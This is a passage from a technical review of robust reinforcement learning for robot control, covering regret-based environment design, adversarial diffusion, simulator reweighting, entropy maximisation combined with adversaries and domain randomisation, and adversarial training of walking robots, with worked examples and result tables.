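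$$\text{Regret}(\pi,P)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',P)-J(\pi,P).$$

The invented returns below show the difference.

| Environment | Best possible return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Icy floor | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Icy slope | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Floor with no friction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises return chooses a floor with no friction, where the policy can learn nothing. Regret is the gap between the best policy's return and the current policy's, so it is zero in impossible environments, where both fail. An adversary that maximises regret therefore chooses an icy floor, where the policy can improve its return the most.

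Nobody knows the best possible return in advance, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the policy's. A third learner designs the environments and receives the estimated regret as its reward, which favours environments that the antagonist can solve but the policy cannot yet. As both agents improve, the environments become harder. In experiments, the resulting agents transferred better to unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with domain randomisation or a return-minimising adversary.

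The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If neither agent can walk on ice, the estimated regret on the icy floor is zero and the designer ignores it. Low regret also doesn't guarantee a high minimum return. In the table, the policy earns less on the icy slope than on the icy floor, but the designer rarely chooses the slope because even the best policy earns only 20 there. Tanabe and colleagues therefore describe regret methods as an attempt to generalise across the range without being too conservative, and distinguish this from their own goal of maximising worst-case return. PAIRED also takes a lot of computation, since it trains three learners to obtain one policy.

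### Generating bad episodes with a diffusion model

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) introduces AD-RRL, a method that obtains varied training experience from a learned model while the simulator stays the same. The learned model is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a sequence of ten states and actions.

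AD-RRL repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy in the nominal simulator and store the episodes.
2. Train the diffusion model to imitate these episodes and a second network to predict their returns.
3. Generate new sequences from real starting states, and at each denoising step shift the states slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted return.
4. Train the policy on the generated sequences.

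CVaR lets an adversary multiply any probability by at most $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen fraction of episodes, and this limit determines the size of the shift. AD-RRL divides the allowance evenly over the $N$ denoising steps, so each step may contribute a factor of $(1/\alpha)^{1/N}$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and ten steps, the factor is about 1.26 per step, and $1.26^{10}\approx10$. The guarantee is approximate because the proof covers only the centre of each shifted distribution, and samples further out can exceed the limit.

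Foffano and colleagues trained every method for 1.5 million steps and then changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength. The table gives training times and average returns in the nominal environment. DR-PPO is domain randomisation with PPO, and PolyGRAD is the diffusion method that AD-RRL extends with an adversarial shift.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Training time per task |
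|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | 30 minutes |
| DR-PPO | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 | 30 minutes |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 | 2 to 3.5 hours |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | 2 days 14 hours |
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | 3 days 20 hours |

AD-RRL showed no clear loss in performance in the nominal environment, and its average return under changed physics was higher than that of DR-PPO and M2TD3 on most tasks. The comparison reports the average at each setting, with no separate measure of the worst case. AD-RRL's return also dropped at some extreme settings, such as a very heavy cart under the inverted pendulum. Foffano and colleagues suspect that the generated sequences stay too close to the nominal physics to prepare the policy for such changes.

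The comparison with PolyGRAD best isolates the effect of the adversarial shift. PolyGRAD did slightly better on the nominal hopper and worse when the physics changed, which suggests that the shift improves robustness. The comparison with domain randomisation is much less informative because DR-PPO has a different base algorithm and no learned model. The advantage over M2TD3 is also doubtful on Hopper, where M2TD3 scored only 362. Tanabe and colleagues reported an average of about 2,700 for M2TD3 on a hopper with varied friction, although they trained it for 2 million steps.

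A further experiment gave the methods without a learned model twice as many training steps. AD-RRL still did better than them or about as well on most tasks, but M2TD3 overtook it on Walker under changed physics. AD-RRL also needs by far the most computation of any method here. It took 92 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, while DR-PPO took half an hour on a laptop. The adversarial shift and its return predictor account for 30 of the 92 hours, and the diffusion model for nearly all the rest.

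### Reweighting both simulators and next states

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, apply two kinds of pessimism to a set of randomised simulators. Their method, RAPO, builds on PPO.

The first kind shifts weight towards the simulators in which the policy does badly. For each simulator $k$, RAPO computes a score $h_k$, the critic's average value of the states that the simulator produces next. The simulator's weight is then

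$$w_k\ \propto\ \rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is its original weight. With three equally likely simulators, scores of 10, 8 and 5, and $\beta=0.2$, the new weights are 19%, 29% and 52%. With $\beta=0$ they would stay equal, and with a very large $\beta$ the third simulator would take everything. The designer does not choose $\beta$ directly but sets a limit on the KL divergence between the new and old weights, which is 0.08 in this example. Unlike EPOpt, RAPO keeps some weight on the easy simulators.

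The second kind of pessimism acts on single transitions. When the critic calculates its target, RAPO replaces the average value of the possible next states with the lowest value that an adversary can reach within another KL budget, $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta V(s')}\right]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right\}.$$

Suppose two next states are equally likely and have values of 10 and 6, so their average is 8. With a budget of $\epsilon=0.33$, the adversary can raise the probability of the worse state to 88%, which lowers the average to about 6.5. The adversary would need a budget of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to lower it to 6. $\eta$ determines how strongly the adversary favours bad states, and a small network called AdvNet predicts $\eta$ for each state and action.

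Each simulator is deterministic, so the next states differ because the simulators differ. The second adversary can therefore favour different simulators in different states, as under rectangularity. The first adversary applies the same weights in every state, which is closer to the case of a robot whose mass is uncertain but fixed.

Kim and Sreenath trained policies on a simulated Walker2d with parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times normal. They then varied mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, with five seeds. Inside the training range, RAPO's returns were close to PPO's. Outside it, RAPO had higher average returns than PPO, domain randomisation, RARL and EPOpt. Results on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper followed the same pattern.

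In a second task, a quadrotor carries a load on a flexible cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The shifted test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, with random forces up to twice as large. The table gives the average distance between the load and its intended path.

| Method | Error, training conditions | Error, shifted conditions | Crashes, shifted conditions |
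|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO reduces the error under shifted conditions by about a third compared with domain randomisation, with no increase in error in training conditions. The errors exclude crashed flights, which makes the methods that crash most look better than they are. EPOpt has a slightly lower error than domain randomisation under shifted conditions but a higher crash rate and the highest error in training conditions, so these results do not clearly reproduce its advantage on the hopper. The crash rates are rough. Kim and Sreenath say they are based on 20 episodes, which cannot produce figures such as 12% or 16%, and even a method with no crashes in 20 flights could have a true crash rate above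 10%.

The ablations remove each part of RAPO in turn. Weighting all simulators equally lowered returns outside the training range, most of all at the extremes, but made little difference near the normal settings. Removing AdvNet also reduced robustness, and removing both AdvNet and the simulator weighting caused the steepest decline. The weighting has a clear effect of its own. AdvNet's effect is harder to judge because the version without it still calculates $\eta$ numerically, so that ablation may mostly compare two ways of computing the same number.

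RAPO has to run every transition it scores through several simulators, so each update takes more computation than a PPO update. On Ant, increasing the number of simulators from 4 to 16 raised the normalised return from 0.50 to 0.62, but using 32 gave no further gain (0.61). All these runs finished within 45 minutes.

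## Training with all three techniques at once

Most of the methods so far leave out one of the three techniques. QARL combines entropy maximisation with an adversary but trains in a single simulator, while EPOpt and RAPO search randomised simulators for bad cases but don't maximise the policy's entropy. Adding the missing technique takes little programming, but predicting the result is harder because each technique changes the effects of the other two, and hardly anyone has tested all three together.

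### The joint objective

Averaging the adversarial objective of Reddi and colleagues over randomised simulators gives an objective that contains all three techniques:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu:\,\|b_t\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t,b_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big)\right]\right].$$

The policy $\pi$ chooses actions $a_t$ to maximise the whole expression, and the adversary $\nu$ chooses disturbances $b_t$ to minimise it. The outer average is over simulator parameters $\xi$ drawn from the distribution $p$, and the last term is the policy's entropy bonus. QARL also gives the adversary an entropy bonus, which this version omits.

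Setting the adversary's budget $\epsilon$ to zero leaves domain randomisation with maximum-entropy training. Setting the entropy weight $\alpha$ to zero and using one simulator leaves RARL. The minimum over adversaries is outside the average over simulators, so a single adversary has to do harm across all the simulators. If the minimum were inside the average, the adversary could use a different strategy in each simulator, which would make the problem harder for the policy.

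The designer has to choose three settings:

| Setting | What it controls | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy coefficient $\alpha$ | How much return the policy gives up to stay random | The policy relies on one course of action | The policy is too random for precise tasks |
| Adversary budget $\epsilon$ | How strongly the adversary can disturb the robot | The policy learns little from the disturbances | The policy cannot learn the task |
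| Randomisation range $p$ | Which simulators the policy trains in | The real robot lies outside the range | The policy gets little practice in any one region |

*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined two of the techniques by training SAC, which maximises entropy, against an adversary that adds its own command to each joint of a three-fingered robot claw. The claw had to turn an object by 180°. Both players' commands range from −1 to 1, and the adversary's budget is an amplitude that scales its commands. The researchers trained with an amplitude of 0.6, which had produced the most robust policy in many trials. Under attack, plain SAC did well up to an amplitude of about 0.2 and the adversarially trained policy up to about 0.6, and both failed above 0.8. SAC's entropy term alone thus gave little protection against this adversary, and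 adversarial training extended the protection roughly to the budget used in training.

### One round of training

A complete training loop can combine SAC's updates with the alternating scheme that RARL introduced:

1. At the start of each episode, draw mass, friction and the other parameters from the randomisation range.
2. At each step, sample an action from the policy and a disturbance from the adversary, cut the disturbance down to the budget, and apply both in the simulator.
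3. Store the state, the policy's action, the reward and the next state.
4. Train the policy's critic on stored transitions. The target for each is $r+\gamma\,[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')]$, where $a'$ is a fresh action sampled in the next state $s'$.
5. Update the policy to favour actions with a high value of $Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$.
6. Raise $\alpha$ if the policy's entropy is below its target, and lower it otherwise.
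7. After a set number of episodes, freeze the policy. Run new episodes, again with random parameters, and train the adversary and its own critic on the negated reward.
8. Return to step 1. When training ends, discard the adversary.

Suppose the reward in step 4 is 1, the critic's estimate for the next state and action is 50, the policy's probability density for that action is 0.1, and $\alpha=0.2$. The entropy bonus is then $0.2\times(-\ln 0.1)\approx0.2\times2.30=0.46$, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the target is $1+0.99\times50.46\approx50.96$.

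All three techniques affect this number. The simulator's parameters and the adversary's push both influence the next state, and the entropy term adds the bonus. The policy's critic receives neither the parameters nor the push as input, so it treats both as unpredictable parts of the environment. The memory also contains transitions from earlier rounds, so the policy partly trains against adversaries that no longer exist.

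### Two routes across a slippery floor

A task with a single decision shows how the techniques change a policy. A robot can take a fast or a slow route. The fast route pays 10 if the floor grips and 2 if it is slippery, and the slow route pays 5 and 4. If the floor is slippery with probability $p$, the average returns are

$$\text{fast: } 10-8p,\qquad\qquad \text{slow: } 5-p.$$

Domain randomisation makes the floor slippery in half of all episodes. The fast route then has an average return of 6 and the slow one 4.5, so the policy learns to take the fast route.

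Adversarial training now adds an adversary that can raise the probability of a slippery floor from 50% to 80%. It always raises it to 80%, because slip lowers the return on both routes. The fast route then averages 3.6 and the slow one 4.2, so the policy switches to the slow route. The two routes are equal at $p=5/7$, or about 71%, so an adversary limited to 70% would not have changed the policy. This adversary reweights the simulators instead of pushing the robot. It can multiply the probability of slip by 1.6, so the policy in effect maximises CVaR over the worst 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of cases.

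Finally, add entropy with a coefficient of 1. Each route's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its average return, which gives the slow route

$$\frac{e^{4.2}}{e^{4.2}+e^{3.6}}\approx0.65.$$

The next table compares the three policies in four situations. Training never included a blocked route.

| Test | Always fast | Always slow | Mixed, 65% slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain grip | 10 | 5 | 6.77 |
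| Certain slip | 2 | 4 | 3.29 |
| Slow route blocked, fast route pays 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fast route blocked, slow route pays 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.58 |

When the floor is certain to be slippery, adding entropy maximisation lowers the reward by 0.71. Adversarial training has already prepared the policy for slip, so random choices just send the robot down the worse route about a third of the time. When something blocks the slow route, entropy maximisation raises the reward by 0.71, because the policy that always takes that route gets no reward. The designer never modelled this obstacle, and neither the adversary nor domain randomisation could produce it.

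Entropy doesn't help against every unmodelled change, though. If the obstacle blocks the fast route instead, the mixed policy earns 1.42 less than the slow one. When exactly one route is blocked, the mixed policy has the advantage of never earning zero, but it does better than the slow policy on average only if the slow route is the blocked one more than two-thirds of the time.

A designer who expects blocked routes can do better by modelling them. Against an adversary that may block either route, the best policy takes the slow route a third of the time and gets an average return of at least 1.33. No entropy coefficient produces this policy, because the slow route has the higher return in training, so a policy trained with the entropy bonus takes it at least half the time.

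### Overlap between the techniques

Two techniques may protect against the same risk. If randomisation in the example made the floor slippery in 75% of episodes, the policy would choose the slow route even without an adversary, by 4.25 to 4. Adding an adversary with a limit of 80% would not change this choice but would require training a second learner.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) suggests using such overlap to narrow the randomisation range, since adding an adversarial uncertainty set could maintain the same robustness. However, its experiments compare the two techniques as alternatives and do not test the narrower range.

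The overlap is only partial when the adversary can find disturbances that random sampling rarely produces. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), a four-legged robot trained with domain randomisation survived stronger pushes than one trained without it, but still fell when a learned adversary chose pushes of up to 100 newtons. A strong push at the worst moment of a stride is rare among random pushes, but an adversary can apply one in every episode.

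### Conservatism and precise tasks

Each technique can lower the nominal return, but the losses do not simply add. In the two-route example, the adversary lowers the return on a gripping floor from 10 to 5, and entropy then raises it to 6.77 by sending the robot down the fast route more often. On a task that needs precise movements, entropy is more likely to increase the loss.

In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) construct a small task in which an agent chooses between a good state and a bad one, then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, numbers from −0.1 to 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. An ordinary agent chooses the good state and then a number close to zero.

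With an entropy coefficient of 1, the bad state is more attractive. For continuous actions, the entropy of a uniform choice is the logarithm of the width of its range. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, the two states are worth

$$\text{good: } 1+\log 0.2\approx-0.61,\qquad\qquad \text{bad: } -1+\log 2\approx-0.31.$$

SAC learned to choose the bad state, while PPO chose the good one. More training would not help SAC, because the bad state is optimal under the objective it maximises. The good state becomes the better choice when the entropy coefficient is below about 0.87.

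The researchers observed a similar failure in a quadrotor that had to follow a path. SAC learned quickly with simplified dynamics but always failed with a more realistic model, while PPO succeeded with the realistic model. The realistic model requires precise control because few actions keep the aircraft recoverable. An adversary may create the same problem on an otherwise easy task, since a strong push can leave only a few actions that prevent a fall.

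Randomisation can also reduce performance. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that a policy trained on widely different dynamics may choose actions that are safe under all of them, and so move cautiously even on the nominal robot. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) reports a loss of this kind in a version of SAC trained with random faults in the motors, dynamics and surroundings. Its average return across the randomised conditions improved, but it did worse than SAC without randomisation under some faults. Both versions used the same network and entropy tuning, so the range of faults is the likely cause.

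### Why the settings need retuning together

An entropy coefficient that works well on its own can be too high once an adversary is added. With randomisation alone, the fast route is ahead by 1.5, and a coefficient of 1 gives the worse route a probability of 18%. With the adversary, the slow route is ahead by only 0.6, and the same coefficient gives the worse route a probability of 35%, so the policy is more random. Returning to 18% would require lowering the coefficient to 0.4.

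SAC's automatic adjustment would make this correction, but the designer then has to choose an entropy target, and an adversary or a wider randomisation range can also change which target is suitable. For instance, a robot that has to brace against strong pushes may need more precise movements than before.

Tuning all three settings together takes many more training runs than tuning them one at a time. Trying five values of each separately takes 15 configurations, whereas trying every combination takes 125, or 625 training runs with five random seeds each. Tuning one setting at a time may miss the best combination, though, if, as here, the best coefficient depends on the budget.

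### Deploying only the mean action

A SAC policy for a robot usually outputs the mean and standard deviation of a distribution for each motor command. The policy samples commands from these distributions during training, but engineers often use only the means when they run the finished policy, because random commands make the robot's movements jerky. The deployed policy then has no action noise, however high the entropy coefficient was during training.

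In the two-route example, the equivalent is to take the more likely route every time. The mixed policy then becomes the slow policy, so entropy maximisation no longer affects its behaviour. Its return on a slippery floor rises from 3.29 to 4, and its return with the slow route blocked falls from 0.71 to zero.

Training with noise can still have a lasting effect in longer tasks. Eysenbach and Levine argue that noise in a policy's own actions prepares it for disturbances. A robot that stumbles at random near a ledge learns to keep its distance, and its mean actions will also keep it away from the ledge. But the mean actions may lose the variety of routes that got the puck past a new obstacle in their pushing experiment.

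Switching off the action noise after training also makes the policy predictable, so a new adversary may find a weakness that the noise had hidden. A fair test would therefore run the policy with sampled actions and with mean actions, and train a new adversary against each version.

### Entropy with strong randomisation on humanoid robots

Two of the three techniques already work together on real humanoid robots. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids with FastSAC and FastTD3, versions of SAC and TD3 for thousands of simulated robots running in parallel. Only FastSAC maximises entropy.

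The robots had to walk at a commanded speed on flat and rough ground. The researchers randomised mass, friction, motor gains, action delay and, on the G1, the centre of mass. They also pushed the robots at random, without an adversary choosing the pushes. In the ordinary setting, a push came every 5 to 10 seconds. In the harder setting, Push-Strong, one came every 1 to 3 seconds, or about ten times in a full 20-second episode.

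FastSAC and FastTD3 trained walking policies in about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, much faster than PPO, which struggled with the frequent pushes. FastSAC did slightly better than FastTD3 in several walking tasks and when the G1 had to imitate a long dance. Seo and colleagues hypothesise that maximum-entropy exploration explains these differences.

The results measure learning speed more than robustness. The walking experiments track how well the robots follow the commanded speed as training proceeds, in simulators with the same kinds of variation as in training. A robustness test would freeze the trained policies and expose them to stronger pushes or a kind of change absent from training. FastSAC also differs from PPO in reusing data, as well as in its treatment of entropy. This reuse may account for most of the difference in speed, because FastTD3 also reuses data and had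 a similar advantage over PPO without an entropy term.

FastSAC worked only after careful retuning. An earlier version had been unstable on humanoids, and a high initial entropy coefficient sometimes caused excessive exploration. The researchers started the coefficient at 0.001 and capped the standard deviation of the actions at 1, where a common implementation allows about 7.4. Adjusting the coefficient automatically always worked better than fixing it. The best entropy target for walking was zero, which is about as random as choosing each motor command uniformly from a range of width 1. The best target for imitating human motion was lower, equivalent to a width of about 0.61. The researchers chose these values for training performance, so they may not be the best values for robustness.

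In *FlashSAC* (2026), another fast version of SAC used extensive randomisation to train a G1 to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes, compared with about 3 hours for PPO. *FastDSAC* (2026) also transferred maximum-entropy policies from simulation to a real G1, with an entropy target of zero. However, *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which accompanies a new SAC implementation for a widely used robot-learning library, states that SAC and similar methods have consistently failed to match PPO in massively parallel training. SAC's advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on the implementation. Hamed and colleagues' study of randomisation ranges also found no consistent advantage for SAC.

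Fast training would make it more practical to tune all three techniques together. At 15 minutes per run, the 125 combinations of settings would take about 31 hours on one graphics processor, although training an adversary would add to that time.

### Few experiments separate all three

A full ablation would train eight versions of one base algorithm, covering every combination from none of the techniques to all three, and test them on the same unfamiliar changes. The versions without entropy maximisation would have to use the same code with an entropy coefficient near zero. Very few such experiments have been published. None of the 17 robust methods in the library by Chen and colleagues combines all three techniques. The library's version of domain randomisation can use SAC but has no adversary, and its version of RARL uses PPO or TRPO.

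Results for pairs can't replace such an ablation, as the two-route example shows. With randomisation alone, the policy earns 2 on a floor that is certain to be slippery. Adding entropy raises this to 2.36, and adding the adversary instead raises it to 4. With all three techniques the policy earns 3.29, so adding entropy lowers the return by 0.71 when the adversary is present, even though it raises the return when the adversary is absent.

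Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) come close to combining all three techniques in *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve even when one or two of its nine joints had failed. They used SAC as the base algorithm, fixed each failed joint at a random angle, and searched for the failures that most harmed the current policy. The search finds the most harmful single failure, then the second failure that does the most harm when added to it. This takes at most 18 evaluations, fewer than the 36 possible pairs, but may miss the worst pair. The policy trains with the selected failures for a number of episodes before the search runs again.

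They trained in simulation and tested on a real hand without further training. With random noise added to the actions, their policy succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts and plain SAC succeeded in 3. Plain SAC is a weak baseline, because in another test on the real hand it could not turn the valve even when all the hand's joints worked. So part of the difference may come from better transfer to the real robot rather than from resistance to noise.

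The experiment also does not show how much each technique contributed. Yang and colleagues chose SAC because they expected an algorithm without an entropy term to explore too narrowly around one failure and adapt poorly to the next, but they did not train one for comparison. They also did not compare their search with drawing the failures at random. The policy received a list of the failed joints, and training without this list did not produce a successful policy. This information may therefore have mattered as much as any of the three techniques.

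*Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) introduces SC-SAC, a version of SAC that guards against unfavourable changes to the robot's state. It uses a wider set of baselines, comparing SC-SAC with plain SAC, SAC plus an adversary that interferes with actions, and domain randomisation. SC-SAC had higher average returns than SAC with the action adversary on most tasks. Domain randomisation worked well for the changes used in training but poorly for others, whereas SC-SAC was robust to changes in mass and friction without having trained on either. The comparison covers single techniques and pairs, but no version combines SAC, an adversary and domain randomisation.

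## Combined training on walking robots

Most learned controllers for walking robots are already trained in randomised simulators, so researchers who want more robustness usually add disturbances, either random ones or ones chosen by a learned adversary. Training against a learned adversary made robots harder to knock over in simulation and in a few small trials on real hardware. The main studies combine randomisation or random disturbances with an adversary, but they use PPO, which doesn't maximise entropy the way FastSAC does.

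### The usual recipe and its random pushes

*KiRAS* (2026) trains a four-legged robot with a typical set of variations. It draws the floor's friction coefficient from the range 0.5 to 1.25, changes the body's mass by −0.5 to +0.25 kg and shifts its centre of mass. It also multiplies the motor gains by 0.8 to 1.2, delays commands by up to 15 milliseconds and pushes the robot every 5 seconds. Two papers on humanoid robots, *CLOT* (2026) and *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026), use stronger pushes.

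| Recipe | Robot | Largest change in speed per horizontal axis | Time between pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KiRAS* | Quadruped | 0.1 m/s | 5 s |
| *CLOT* | Adam Pro humanoid | 0.2 m/s | 3–6 s |
| *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* | Unitree G1 humanoid | 0.5 m/s | 1–3 s |

A push here is a sudden change in the velocity of the robot's body. For a 100 kg humanoid, a change of 0.5 m/s has the same effect as a force of 100 newtons (N) lasting half a second.

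Random pushes rarely come at the worst moment because, unlike an adversary's, they do not depend on the robot's posture. Suppose only one sequence of five pushes, each from one of eight directions, makes a robot fall. Random pushes produce this sequence once in $8^5=32{,}768$ attempts on average, while an adversary that has found it can repeat it in every episode.

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* measured this difference on a simulated ANYmal quadruped walking on flat ground. The researchers tried four standard tests with random forces of up to 100 N on each axis, including constant forces, repeated pushes and short impacts. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but a learned adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with a joystick, and three succeeded.

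### What attacks on quadruped controllers found

The same researchers attacked a much stronger controller, which the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. The adversary could change the user's speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s, falsify the robot's estimated orientation by up to 3°, and apply up to 15 N to its feet. In simulation, no single type of attack toppled the robot, but any two together did.

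In an experiment where the adversary received the negated task reward, as in RARL, it made the robot follow its speed commands badly but did not make it fall. The researchers therefore rewarded the adversary for falls, tilting, shaking and excessive joint torques.

They then attacked the real robot using only false commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance when the orientation errors reached 3°, but not when they stayed within 2°. An error of 3° is realistic, since the robot's own orientation estimate was wrong by almost that much during ordinary indoor walking.

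To repair the controller, the researchers continued its training in simulation, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary with a probability of 5%. A new adversary could no longer topple the robot in simulation or in the real world, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. In simulation, the average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 m/s on four types of terrain. The repaired controller also kept the robot balanced on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller had failed to do so.

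The baseline was the original controller, without the extra training. A fairer control would have trained that controller for the same extra time with randomisation alone. The hardware tests are demonstrations without reported success rates, so they show that the repair can work but not how often.

A simpler experiment shows that such a repair can be narrow. The researchers trained a controller against pushes whose sideways component always pointed the same way. A new adversary that could push to either side made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing toward the side that the first attack had not used.

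### Learning to resist forces from the start

*Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy and an adversary, called the "disturber", together from the start. The simulator randomised friction, motor strength, motor gains and delays, and the disturber chose a force of up to 100 N based on the robot's current state.

Their method limits the robot's loss of performance relative to the force applied. The cost $C$ is the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward received, and $D$ is the intensity of the force. The disturber maximises $C-\eta D$, so a stronger force is worthwhile only if it raises the cost enough. The policy maximises its usual reward subject to

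$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta D-C+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]>0,$$

where $V$ is the expected future cost from a state. Suppose $\eta=0.01$ and the force has an intensity of 50. The policy may then incur a cost of 0.5, or a cost of 0.7 if the next state lowers the expected future cost by more than 0.2. This tolerates a costly sidestep that prevents a fall. Over a long run the changes in $V$ cancel out, so the average cost stays below $\eta$ times the average intensity.

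This bound applies only to the forces the disturber produces. The algorithm updates $\eta$ during training from the recent ratio of cost to force, so the designer does not fix the level of protection in advance.

Long and colleagues compared four policies for the Aliengo quadruped. The baseline trained with random forces whose limit rose gradually to 100 N. One variant added the constraint to the baseline, another used the disturber without the constraint, and the full method used both. All four trained for 5,000 epochs on the same terrains, and the researchers repeated each test 32 times.

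| Test | Result of the full method |
|---|---|
| Continuous random forces up to 100 N | As good as the baseline on slopes, better on stairs and uneven blocks |
| Sudden forces of 150 N, every 4 seconds | More accurate walking, especially on stairs and uneven blocks |
| New disturber trained against each policy | Withstood many attacks, while the other policies failed at the first |

Training against the unconstrained disturber produced the worst policy, which failed immediately on every terrain, even under random forces. Adding a learned adversary to a randomised simulator can therefore produce a worse policy than adding random forces does.

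The baseline trained for as many epochs as the full method, and its schedule for the random forces was suitable, since training collapsed when the forces could reach 100 N from the start. However, the full method also had to train the disturber, and the third test used the type of adversary that the full method had faced in training.

In a harder task, a simulated robot walked on its hind legs. It was trained with forces of up to 50 N and tested with forces of 100 to 150 N. Over 32 runs, it fell far less often with the full method than with the baseline. The hardware evidence is only qualitative. The real Aliengo withstood kicks and pulls on slopes and stairs, and a smaller A1 robot kept standing on its hind legs when heavy objects hit it. The project page by Long and colleagues also compares the policy with the robot's built-in controller on a surface covered in grease, but this comparison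 does not isolate the effect of the disturber.

### Choosing when to attack a humanoid

An adversary that attacks at every step can make a policy too cautious. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises the adversary for each step on which it attacks. The adversary can alter the observations, actions, motor gains and joint torques of a Unitree G1 humanoid. After training, it attacked as the robot began to climb stairs but not on flat ground.

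The domain randomisation baseline used the same types of perturbation with the same limits but drew them at random. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Policy trained with | Under random perturbations | Under learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Learned attacks | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The last two policies perform almost the same under random perturbations, but learned attacks separate them completely. The gap is this large partly because only one of them was trained against such attacks.

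The penalty also helped limit conservatism. Policies trained against constant attacks did worse than the randomisation baseline when nothing disturbed them, and those trained against selective attacks lost less performance as the attacks grew stronger. But the penalty needed tuning. For the humanoid's movement-imitation task, raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the policy, while raising it to 10 left too few attacks to learn from.

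The researchers also ran 20 trials with each policy on each of five real terrains.

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

If the two policies were equally good, differences at least as large as those observed would occur by chance about 3% of the time on slopes and about 2% on stairs. The differences on the other terrains all favour the adversarially trained policy, but each is too small to be convincing on its own. That policy also completed a 48-second dance on the real robot, while the one trained with randomisation lost its balance after 26 seconds.

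The policies in this comparison may not have received equal amounts of training. The adversarial stage starts from an already trained policy, and Zhang and colleagues do not report giving the randomisation baseline the same additional training.

### Combining robustness with adaptation

Another way to avoid needless caution is to behave defensively only in unfamiliar conditions. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) does this with a single policy for the Unitree Go2 quadruped. The policy receives its usual observations plus eight numbers, $z$, that describe the current conditions.

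The simulated robots alternate between two training modes, sometimes within an episode. In one, a network computes $z$ from the simulator's true parameters, and the policy learns to adapt to them. In the other, $z$ is zero and a learned adversary pushes the robot 5% of the time, so the policy learns to behave defensively when $z=0$.

The real robot has no access to the true parameters, so a second network estimates $z$ from recent observations and actions. It produces several estimates, with mean $\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2$, and the policy receives

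$$z=\alpha\mu,\qquad \alpha=e^{-\beta\max(\sigma^2-\delta,\,0)}.$$

If the estimates agree, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the policy adapts as usual. If they disagree, $\alpha$ falls and $z$ moves towards zero. The researchers chose $\beta$ and $\delta$ so that $\alpha$ stays at 1 for the lowest 90% of variances measured in familiar conditions and drops to 0.01 at the 99th percentile.

Every method was trained on flat ground with the same randomisation ranges, including up to 3 kg of extra mass. The moderate tests included a 6 kg load and a 5° slope, and the hard tests included a 9 kg load and a 10° slope. The table gives average returns on a scale from 0 to 1.

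| Method | Familiar conditions | Moderate change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
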